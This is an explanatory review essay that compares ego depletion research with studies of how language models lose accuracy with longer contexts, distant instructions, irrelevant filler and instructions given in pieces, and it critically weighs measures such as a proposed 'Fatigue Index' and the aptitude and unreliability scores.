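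They also doubt the letter-crossing procedure. Crossing out every "e" for 15 minutes is boring, and coping with boredom may itself take self-control, so the easy condition could also have depleted people. *Task Related Effort Electrodermal Activity as an Indicator of Boredom vs. Difficulty* lends this some support. An easy version of a colour-naming task left people more bored and fatigued than a hard version, and neither kind of effort affected their later performance on a handgrip test.

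The result also depends on the choice of outcome. For the figure-tracing task, Vohs and colleagues had planned to combine the time participants spent with the number of sheets they used. Neither the combined measure nor the number of sheets showed a significant effect, but depleted participants gave up significantly sooner, by about 27 seconds out of nearly 17 minutes. A researcher who chose among the three measures after seeing the results could have reported a success. Englert and Bertrams also question whether spending longer on an impossible puzzle counts as better performance.

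Vohs and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that depletion had a larger effect on people who reported more fatigue. As in Dang's analysis, the researchers had not assigned how fatigued each person was. Participants also gave their ratings after the second task, so people who had just done badly or given up may have remembered the first task as more tiring.

The underlying problem is that researchers have no independent measure of the supposed resource. They once thought it might be glucose, but *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* notes that meta-analyses have cast doubt on that. Baumeister also revised the theory after finding that depleted people can still perform well for a good incentive, and now holds that they conserve energy before it runs out. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a person who does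 well after a demanding task may have been depleted but motivated, or never depleted.

Baumeister argues that genuine failures to replicate, in which researchers create the depleted state and see no consequences, are rare. The writing task seems to have created that state, if rated effort is a sign of depletion. Otherwise, defenders of ego depletion need to specify in advance what would be a sign of it.

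### Longer and harder first tasks

Since then, some researchers have made the first task much more demanding. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, in which they had to look away from a cue that suddenly appeared. In the second task, they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, and it hardly varied between samples.

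| Study | Demanding first task | People analysed | Effect ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2016 replication | Selective response to words with an "e" | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues | Crossing out letters, 15 minutes | 1,216 | 0.12 |
| Vohs and colleagues | Restricted writing, 5 minutes | 1,245 | 0.01 |
| Dang and colleagues | Antisaccade task, 30 to 40 minutes | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

Baumeister thinks this result settles the question, and calls ego depletion possibly the best-replicated finding in social psychology. He had suggested that large replications tend to fail when computers replace live interaction with an experimenter. The new study counts against that, since some people took part online.

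Michael Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts the result but thinks it looks like ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists had studied for a century. The effect takes more than half an hour of intense work to produce, whereas the original theory held that a few minutes of self-control could drain a special resource. The result also doesn't support the many earlier findings that relied on brief first tasks, and Inzlicht thinks researchers would have to test each of those again. He estimates that a study using the new procedure needs about 320 people, roughly six times as many as a typical early study.

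Inzlicht's position is better supported, although it is closer to Baumeister's than it sounds. Baumeister now describes depletion as a kind of fatigue, and Hagger and Chatzisarantis had already written in 2016 that they believed in something "analogous to cognitive fatigue" but doubted that short tasks produced it. There is now good evidence that long, hard work has a moderate effect, while brief tasks have at most a small effect in the large studies. This comparison is still indirect, because the studies also used different tasks and none varied duration alone.

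It is less clear what fatigue changes. Inzlicht notes that, according to the main theories of fatigue, tired people become less willing to make an effort, not less able. *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution* reports four preregistered studies, with 686 people in total, in which a very demanding first task made people less cautious on a second task, meaning they gathered less evidence before answering. As in vigilance research, a change in how people decide can lower a score without any loss of ability.

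There is also some evidence of a physical change. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* (Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues, 2024) found sleep-like activity in the prefrontal cortex after prolonged demanding tasks, along with more aggressive behaviour in economic games. This kind of measurement is valuable because it doesn't depend on the performance it is supposed to explain. The finding is evidence that the brain gets tired, but not that there is a separate store of willpower.

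### "Cognitive fatigue" in language models

Two 2026 papers propose a measure of fatigue for language models. The fuller account, *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, defines a Fatigue Index from three quantities that a program can read from inside the model as it writes:

$$FI = 0.40\,\phi_A + 0.35\,\phi_E + 0.25\,\phi_D$$

Each $\phi$ converts one quantity to a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means more fatigue.

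- $\phi_A$ rises as the model gives less attention to the start of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when the model computes the next one, and the index uses the share going to the first 64 tokens.
- $\phi_E$ rises when entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, leaves a "healthy" band from 3.8 to 5.0.
- $\phi_D$ rises with embedding drift, the distance between the model's internal state now and its state at the end of the prompt.

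None of these necessarily means the model is getting worse. Attention shares add up to 1, so attention to new tokens leaves less for old ones. If a model spread its attention evenly, the first 64 tokens would receive all of it at the start and about 35% after 120 more tokens, whether or not the model was still following the instructions. Real attention is uneven, but the index doesn't correct for this dilution. Some drift is also expected, because a model's internal state has to change for it to write anything new.

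The entropy band is even harder to interpret. All nine models in the paper had an average entropy below 3.8, which is unhealthy by this standard. *Chatsparent*, an earlier demonstration by the same group (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), used the same weights but put the healthy band between 1.5 and 3.0. One model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, appears in both papers. Its average entropy in the later paper is about 3.4, which is too uncertain by the earlier standard and too confident by the later one.

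The index does predict repetitive text well. In a set of question-answering runs, its AUROC for picking out the most repetitive quarter was 0.976. This is the chance that a randomly chosen run from that quarter scores higher than a randomly chosen run from the rest, so guessing would give 0.5. Across three sets of questions, the correlation between the index and repetition was 0.82 to 0.86, although the abstract gives 0.94. The paper acknowledges that part of this relationship is built in, because a model that is repeating itself can easily predict the next token, which lowers its entropy.

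Entropy alone scored 0.954 and drift alone 0.929. Attention alone scored 0.307, which is worse than guessing and means that the more repetitive runs tended to give *more* attention to the prompt. Yet attention has the largest weight in the index. The paper justifies this weight by arguing that attention reflects instruction-following, but it doesn't test whether the index predicts failures to follow instructions or factual errors.

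The timing doesn't look much like fatigue either. The runs were at most 120 tokens long, about a paragraph, and the index rose sharply within the first five tokens. Its average was between 0.81 and 0.83, above the alarm threshold of 0.50. Such an early rise is a reason to doubt that the index measures fatigue.

*Chatsparent* also offers remedies, such as inserting the prompt again. This lowered the index from 0.36 to 0.32 in a table based on a single question. But the index counts attention to the prompt, so a lower value isn't evidence of a better answer. By contrast, the ego depletion researchers measured performance on a second task.

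The later paper calls its name an intentional analogy and warns against taking it literally. The index may be useful for stopping a small model that has begun to repeat itself. It isn't evidence of a fatigue-like state, because everything it measures follows from the weights and the text so far. Neither paper tests whether hard work harms performance on an unrelated task more than easy work of the same length does, and researchers would have to show this to support even a loose claim of fatigue.

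### Restarting a model

It is hard to test the same person for ego depletion twice. Gieseler (2020) ran the two-task procedure twice in one session with the same participants and found strong learning effects and difficulty returning them to their starting state. Most researchers therefore compare different people. Because people's abilities vary widely, these studies need hundreds of participants to detect a moderate effect.

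A researcher with a fixed model can save the context after any turn, make a thousand copies and continue each one differently. The copies don't affect each other. The researcher can also delete the first task and see whether performance on the second improves.

This solves the problem of small samples for any one set of questions, but it makes Cohen's $d$ a poor measure, because $d$ divides an effect by the variation between people. Copies of one model may vary very little, so a trivial change could produce a very large $d$. A difference in error rates is easier to interpret.

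Being able to run many trials easily doesn't solve the other problems. A researcher can be certain which text the model received, but still has to check that the "hard" history was hard for the model, for instance by counting its errors. Someone testing a model can also try a hundred prompts in an afternoon and publish the one that produces a decline. That leaves more room for selective reporting than in psychology, where a researcher might have tried five analyses of one experiment.

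## The amount of text and the place of the instruction

Experimenters can also test the effect of length by copying a conversation and changing it. They can vary how much text comes before a question, or move an instruction within that text, and keep everything else the same.

An ordinary conversation doesn't separate these things. Suppose that the instruction comes first and has $s$ tokens, and that each turn adds about $m$ tokens. After $t$ turns, the context length $L$ and the distance $D$ between the instruction and the next reply are

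$$L_t = s + mt, \qquad D_t = mt$$

Turn number, length and distance all rise in step, so a graph of accuracy against any one of them looks much the same as a graph against the other two. Collecting more ordinary conversations doesn't help much, but an experimenter can vary each one separately:

- To vary the number of turns, divide the same text into many short messages or a few long ones.
- To vary the length but not the distance, add text before the instruction.
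- To vary the distance but not the length, move the instruction within a text of fixed size.

The number of turns seems to matter least. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either alone or at the end of conversations of up to 21 turns. When the earlier turns contained only procedural confirmations, the odds of a right answer rather than a wrong one rose with the number of turns in all three models. The models could answer "I don't know", and two of them did so more often in longer conversations, so part of the rise may come from withholding doubtful answers. The odds fell significantly for only one model, and only when the earlier turns pushed it towards the wrong answer.

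*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, also found no meaningful relation between the number of turns and the score. But models became less consistent with their earlier replies as the total length of the user's audio increased. This is weaker evidence, because the test did not compare the same conversations at different lengths.

### How attention spreads over a longer text

Because a model's attention weights add up to 1, irrelevant text can dilute the attention that relevant text receives. Suppose that $k$ tokens are relevant, that $n$ are irrelevant, and that each relevant token gets $r$ times the weight of an irrelevant one. The relevant tokens' share is then

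$$\frac{kr}{kr+n}$$

With 100 relevant tokens and $r = 50$, the relevant tokens receive 83% of the attention when there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 14% when there are 30,000. To get back to 83%, the model would have to give each relevant token 1,500 times the weight of an irrelevant one, instead of 50 times. A model can learn to do this, and it computes attention many times, both in parallel and in successive layers, so long contexts make dilution possible but not certain.

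Position can also matter. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the start of a text is available to everything that follows. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes research showing that the first few tokens receive a lot of attention even when they mean nothing, and that tokens at both ends of a text tend to get more than their meaning justifies, leaving less for the middle.

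*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that this weakness follows from the structure of the models and exists before training starts. In the paper's experiment, the dip in the middle became relatively deeper over the first 100 steps of training. But 100 steps is only the very beginning of training, and the paper leaves open whether special training could remove the dip.

### Padding a problem with nothing

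The most careful attempt to isolate the effect of length is *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, in which Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested five models. They split short problems into a question and the evidence, which contained everything needed to answer it. The model saw the evidence first, then up to about 30,000 tokens of padding, then the question. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HumanEval (programming), plus a simple task of adding three numbers from a list of 50.

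To test whether models fail simply because they can't find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to recite the evidence and question word for word. With essays as padding, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, as many as without padding, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. On the addition task, its accuracy fell from 96% to below 40% within the first 7,000 tokens.

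To make the padding less distracting, they then replaced the essays with blank space, but accuracy still fell. In one example, with 25,000 spaces before the question, a model correctly worked out that $x_2$ was 100, then wrote later in the same reply that the value of $x_2$ was unknown. Next they moved the evidence to just before the question and put the blank space in front of both, so that only the total length changed. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

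Finally, Du and colleagues masked the padding, so the two open models could not attend to it at all. The table shows accuracy without padding and with 30,000 tokens of it. They couldn't mask the padding for the commercial models, so the columns for those models show results with blank space as the padding.

| Task | Llama, masked | Mistral, masked | GPT-4o, blank space | Gemini 2.0, blank space |
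|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 97% → 47% | 66% → 32% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| GSM8K | 86% → 67% | 65% → 49% | 88% → 81% | 83% → 89% |
| MMLU | 63% → 42% | 54% → 42% | 82% → 81% | 82% → 78% |
| HumanEval | 57% → 7% | 35% → 27% | 68% → 65% | 86% → 84% |

The padding received no attention in the masked tests, so dilution can't explain those results. Only the distance between the evidence and the question changed. Du and colleagues connect the results to training, in which models get uneven practice at different positions.

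The paper's summary gives losses of 13.9% to 85% and mentions all five models, but that range can't describe GPT-4o or Gemini, which lost little or nothing on most tasks. The fifth model, a version of Claude, lost 67.6 points on MMLU, which would leave it with about 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that scores below chance has probably stopped giving answers in the expected form, which is a different problem from reasoning badly.

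The models recited the evidence in one test and solved the problem in another. Llama could evidently find the evidence when asked, but "perfect retrieval" doesn't show that it did so while solving the problem.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays added as padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on each of two sets of document questions. Mistral also improved from 70.6% to 76.2% without any padding, so shortening the text isn't the only reason the method works. The method also depends on the model finding the right evidence, which is often the hard part of a real task.

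The experiments show that length and distance can each hurt performance with almost nothing to distract the model, at least in two small models from 2024. They are much weaker evidence about conversations, because all the padding sat inside a single prompt, with no earlier replies and no change in what the user wanted. At 300 tokens per turn, a conversation would take 100 turns to reach 30,000 tokens, so conversations that go wrong after ten turns need another explanation. Blank space also isn't an entirely neutral filler, since training data will rarely contain thousands of consecutive spaces.

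### Unrelated chat before a question

Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) used more realistic filler in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*. They asked six models 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options, after 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of unrelated chat between real people and chatbots. The instructions came after the chat, next to the question.

All six models did worse on average at the longer lengths, by between 3.5% and 13% of their original scores. But most of the loss came early. GPT-4o fell from 52.4% to 45.3% with 4,000 tokens of chat and scored 45.8% with 64,000. Gemini Pro lost 5.7 points by 16,000 tokens and only 0.7 more by 64,000.

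The damage levelled off even with sixteen times as much text, which suggests that it came mainly from having some unrelated chat before the question, rather than from the amount. Hankache and colleagues suggest that a little chat is enough to flip answers the model was unsure of, while no amount changes confident answers. The chat also contained replies from much weaker models, presented as if the tested model had written them, and the model may have imitated them.

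In a second experiment, Hankache and colleagues used other multiple-choice questions, with their answers, as the filler. They gave the instructions either only at the top or both there and just before the final question. The last two columns below are for 64,000 tokens of filler questions from non-scientific subjects such as law and history.

| Model | No earlier text | Unrelated chat, 64,000 tokens | Instructions at top only | Instructions repeated |
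|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 45.8% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 42.1% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 39.2% | 20.5% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 38.4% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 35.2% | 31.5% | 34.5% |

Repeating the instructions recovered most of the loss in most models, even though it made the context slightly longer, so distance from the instructions did far more harm here than length. The content of the filler also mattered. With the instructions at the top and 64,000 tokens of *science* questions in between, Gemini Flash scored 34.0% instead of 12.8%.

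When Hankache and colleagues read the replies, they found that the biggest problem behind the drop in the fourth column was formatting, rather than a loss of scientific ability. Models often chose an answer but wrote it in a form that the grading program couldn't recognize. This is still a failure to follow an instruction from far back in the text, and it would matter to anyone whose software depends on the format. But a reader who saw only "a 73% drop in accuracy" would misunderstand what had gone wrong.

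### A website built over ten turns

In *FRONTALK*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models on a long task that resembles real work. A simulated user asks for a website and requests changes over ten turns, and an agent then checks whether the finished site has each requested feature. Because the model writes code at every turn, the context can easily exceed 100,000 tokens. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also gave models all the requests in one message.

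Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse over ten turns, and its performance fell sharply in the later ones. To find out whether length was responsible, Wu and colleagues limited how much the model could write in each reply, using 12 of the 100 conversations:

| Limit per reply | Replies cut off | Features working |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tokens | 5% | 42.0% |
| 20,000 tokens | 23% | 44.6% |
| 10,000 tokens | 88% | 47.8% |
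| 30,000 tokens, all requests in one message | 6% | 76.1% |

The strictest limit recovered 5.8 points of the 34.1-point gap between the ten-turn and single-message results, or about a sixth. The test used only 12 conversations, so this gain could be due to chance. The test may also understate the benefit of a shorter context, because a limit that cuts off 88% of replies probably damages some of the code.

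A longer context doesn't necessarily make this task harder. GPT-4o scored higher over ten turns (56.0%) than with a single message (51.4%), as did Gemini 2.5 Pro (75.0% versus 57.2%). A more widespread problem was that new code overwrote working features, and GPT-4o lost 21.4% of them this way. When Wu and colleagues repeated all the earlier requests to it, the loss fell to 6.3%, which again suggests that bringing an instruction closer can help more than the added text hurts.

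### Filler of the same length

Shortening a conversation may improve the result because there is less text or because something harmful was removed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated these explanations in conversations where users reveal a task piece by piece. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the length of the original reply. Across 264 conversations, the final score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the short version and by 0.068 with the long one. The gain must have come from removing what the replies said, since also shortening them made almost no difference. These conversations were fairly short, though, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of length at 100,000 tokens.

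Other controls support the same conclusion. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) studied prompts with many items to process at once. Models did worse as the number of items grew, but padding each item with sentences such as "The sky is blue" made little difference. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), combining three coding requests into one long prompt lowered scores a little, but making the requests one at a time lowered them much more.

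The kind of filler also matters, as it did when Serval's blocks of text disrupted a model's counting. *MT-OSC* (2026) added one or two turns to conversations in which the instructions arrived in pieces. Scores fell by about 8% when the added turns diverted the conversation and by 2.5% to 3% with two other kinds of added turn.

### Position effects from 2023 to 2026

The best-known position effect is "lost in the middle". In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. As *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) recounts, accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and fell when it was in the middle. The same paper points out that a standing instruction differs from a fact the model has to look up, because the instruction applies to everything the model does. A result about finding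 facts may therefore not carry over to a rule given at the start of a conversation.

On the original kind of task, the effect is now very small in large models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the answer at five positions among 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. Chance would produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores, so the large models may have no position effect in English. The gap was larger in some other languages; for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic, it was 6.2 points. Twenty documents is also a modest amount of text by current standards.

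In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of position on reasoning can depend on the type of filler. They put a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long context, and varied the length and the filler. Position made almost no difference in three of the five older models when the filler was neutral prose, even at 64,000 tokens. But it made a very large difference in some models when the filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions. MiMo-v2-Flash, for example, solved 96% of the problems at the end of a 64,000-token context and 8% of those in the middle.

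The four newer models did better with this filler, but not when it consisted of unanswered questions:

| Model | Solved problems as filler, 64,000 tokens (end → middle) | Unanswered questions as filler, 8,000 tokens (end → middle) |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |

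Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so the small differences mean little. The large ones may not reflect weaker reasoning, because the older models had often solved the wrong problem. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues accept that interference from similar questions might describe the failure better than position does. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy at 8,000 tokens.

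Length alone did little harm in this experiment. With the problem at the end of 64,000 tokens of solved examples, all nine models still got at least 90% right, including Qwen 2.5-7B, which is about as small as the models that lost so much accuracy in Du and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible, since the solved examples may have helped and the whole problem stayed in one place here. Together they show how much a "length effect" depends on the model and on how the experimenter adds text.

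Developers now test much longer contexts. One test, MRCR, uses a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times and gets different replies. As *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) explains, the model must then reproduce one particular reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, gives these scores for conversations with eight identical requests:

| Context length in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
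|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Finding and copying a passage from a very long text is therefore nearly solved for the best model, although its predecessor still lost almost 18 points when the length doubled. Du and colleagues' results suggest that a model that can copy a passage may not be able to reason with it.

Tasks that require working through the whole text still get harder with length. In GraphWalks, the model is given a long list of connections between points, and one version asks it to trace outwards from a starting point. According to the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's report, the company's Mythos 5 model scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with 1 million. The older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But a longer list has more connections to search, so some of this decline probably comes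 from a harder task. When asked instead for a point's "parents" in lists of 1 million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5.

### A long message and a long conversation

Experiments that isolate text length have found a real effect in some models and almost none in others, with the largest effects in small and older models. Current frontier models have improved most at simple retrieval, but they still have trouble when similar passages compete with the relevant one or when a task involves operations over a whole document. Nobody has yet published results from Du and colleagues' masking test on a frontier model, so we don't know whether the underlying weakness is gone or only harder to see.

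A model receives a conversation as one text, so an effect of length alone should also appear when a user pastes a long document into the first message. Researchers can test this by asking the same question after a 60,000-token conversation and after a single message containing 60,000 tokens of neutral text, with the instructions equally far from the question in both. If the model does well after the message and badly after the conversation, length doesn't explain the difference.

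## Instructions that arrive in pieces

A long message and a conversation also differ in when the user says what they want. People often start with a vague request and add the details over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models scored 39% lower on average when a task arrived in pieces than when they received all of it at once. The conference version (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

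### One task, given five ways

The researchers took around 100 complete instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to software tools, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. They split each instruction into pieces with the help of a language model, then checked and edited the results. The first piece gives the overall aim, and each later one adds a detail. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers the first message with a number has to make up these details.

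In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, whichever best fitted the conversation. The test scored every answer attempted by the model being tested and kept the best score, so that model had several chances. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

Laban and colleagues compared five ways of giving the same task. These are the average scores of two models on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers:

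| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| One message | All the pieces in a single list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Piece by piece | At most one new piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Final recap | Piece by piece, then every piece again in a last message | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Running recap | Each message repeats the earlier pieces and adds one | 65.3 | 61.8 |

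The main experiment tested 15 models under the first three conditions, running each instruction ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task when the instruction came piece by piece. GPT-4.1, for example, dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

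With all the pieces in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The researchers had discarded instructions on which models scored below 80% of the original in a trial of the one-message version, so rewording in general probably lowers performance more than the 95.1% figure suggests. But discarding those instructions means that rewording has less effect on the comparison between one message and several. Testing the one-message version matters more for systems that search documents before answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question into conversational pieces can change what the search finds, even if the meaning stays the same.

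### Best-case ability and unreliability

Laban and colleagues also asked whether models had lost the ability to do the tasks or had become less consistent. If $S_1, \dots, S_N$ are the scores from $N$ runs of the same instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100, then

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = Q_{90}(S), \qquad U = Q_{90}(S) - Q_{10}(S)$$

where $Q_{90}$ and $Q_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. $P$ is the average score, $A$ is "aptitude", a best-case score, and $U$ is "unreliability", the gap between good and bad runs.

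When instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by about 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. GPT-4.1's best-case score fell from 82 to 71, and its 10th-percentile score fell further, from 68 to 24.

The same drop in average success can reflect different problems, as an example from Laban and colleagues shows. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of runs when it gets the full instructions at once and 60% when they arrive in pieces. If there are ten instructions, the model may now fail every run on three that it used to solve, which is a loss of aptitude. Or it may still be able to solve nearly all of them, but only in six or seven of every ten runs, which is a loss of reliability.

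For right-or-wrong tasks, however, the definitions favour the second description. An instruction run ten times gets the maximum aptitude score if just two runs succeed. If a model's success rate fell from 90% to 60% on every instruction, its aptitude would stay close to 100 and its unreliability would rise from about 30 to about 96. "A minor loss in aptitude" can therefore accompany a large fall in the chance of success. The result does show that, on a good run, models could still solve most of these tasks when the instructions arrived in pieces.

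Reducing the randomness in the models' choice of words did not fix this. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when it got the full instructions at once, but only from 41 to about 30 when the instructions came in pieces. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### The loss appears with two pieces

If length caused the loss, it should start small and grow as the conversation continues. Laban and colleagues tested this with 31 instructions that they could divide into anything from one to eight pieces. The table shows the 90th and 10th percentile scores:

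| Pieces | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 81 | 90 and 58 |
| 2 | 87 and 38 | 68 and 23 |
| 4 | 91 and 26 | 74 and 16 |
| 8 | 90 and 19 | 69 and 13 |

GPT-4o's 10th percentile score fell by 43 points when the instructions were split into two pieces, and by only another 19 when they were split into eight. Length can't be the main cause, because a two-turn conversation is very short, and even in the full experiment, conversations outside the summarizing task rarely needed more than 8,000 tokens.

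Laban and colleagues conclude that once an instruction is split in two, splitting it further makes little difference. That fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o, whose bad runs kept getting worse as the pieces increased. But each extra piece also added a turn, so the experiment can't show whether the pieces or the turns caused the further decline.

### Early guesses

The proposed explanation is that models answer too soon. They guess at missing details, and when the real ones arrive, they patch the earlier answer instead of starting again. On the Python and mathematics tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

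This comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody assigned models to answer early or late. The timing may also be misleading, because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers counted only the turns that took place, every correct first attempt would fall in the last fifth by definition.

Answers also got longer with each attempt. Correct Python programs were 27% longer when the instruction came in pieces, as one would expect if they still contained code from earlier guesses. But *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that answers shrank from 86 characters on the first attempt to 57 on the tenth, although the same questions got only 18 characters in a single turn. Accuracy rose from 34% on the first attempt to 51% on the sixth, then fell to 26% on the tenth. The late fall may be due to another change in the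 sample, since conversations that need ten attempts are probably the hard ones.

The final recap is better evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. Its last message contains everything in the one-message condition, and the model keeps credit for any correct answer it gave earlier. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with one message, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a model's earlier replies are only part of the problem. Their five models, given the same split instructions, lost an average of about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.027 across all 2,973 conversations, or roughly a seventh of that loss. Scores rose by 0.223 on commands to software tools but fell by 0.133 on Python functions, perhaps because the replacement removed useful code that the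 models had been building on.

Repeating the pieces at the end recovered about half the loss in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The two experiments used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but having to assemble scattered details seems to hurt performance more than the wrong attempts do.

Warning the model hardly helped. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that details might be missing and that it could ask for them, its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) proposes rewarding models in training for not answering while a question is still unanswerable.

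### Newer models

All the models in the original study are now old. The ICLR award committee discussed this but still considered the conclusions relevant to the best models, according to *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026).

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026) reports that the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation* (2026), gives only the original 39%.

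Some of this improvement may come from a different baseline. The Decoder says the retest compared results with those from giving all the pieces in one message, whereas the original 39% loss was measured against the full instruction. Against the one-message condition, the original loss works out at between 36% and 37%. The article's headline also says the loss happens "when you chat too long", although the test didn't vary length separately.

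In a more recent comparison, from September 2026, Li and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and GPT-4o lost 0.193. The two newer models lost less than GPT-4o on the same instructions, but they still declined.

### Does the model lack information?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the loss is real but explain it differently. They consider early guessing a reasonable strategy, because training rewards helpful replies and users may not want a string of questions. In their view, models can do the task but don't know what the user wants. They separate the two parts like this:

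$$p(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} p(R \mid I)\; p(I \mid C)$$

Here $R$ is the reply, $C$ the context and $I$ a possible intention. The first factor represents how well the model carries out a known intention, and the second how well it infers the intention from the conversation. When the user leaves something out, the model assumes they mean what an average user would mean. Liu and colleagues argue that scale alone can't solve the problem, because a larger model would only get better at guessing what the average user wants.

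To test this, they added a second model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers that request. The mediator follows written rules, which another model produced by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions that had worked. The researchers set aside five examples per task for this and averaged five runs of everything else:

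| Model | Full instruction | Piece by piece | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered around 60% of the loss in each model. Two simpler remedies did much less for GPT-4o-mini. Summarizing the conversation brought its score to 54.7, and a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns brought it to 56.5. Forgetting therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem. Liu and colleagues also revealed the pieces in a logical order, so a jumbled order can't be the cause.

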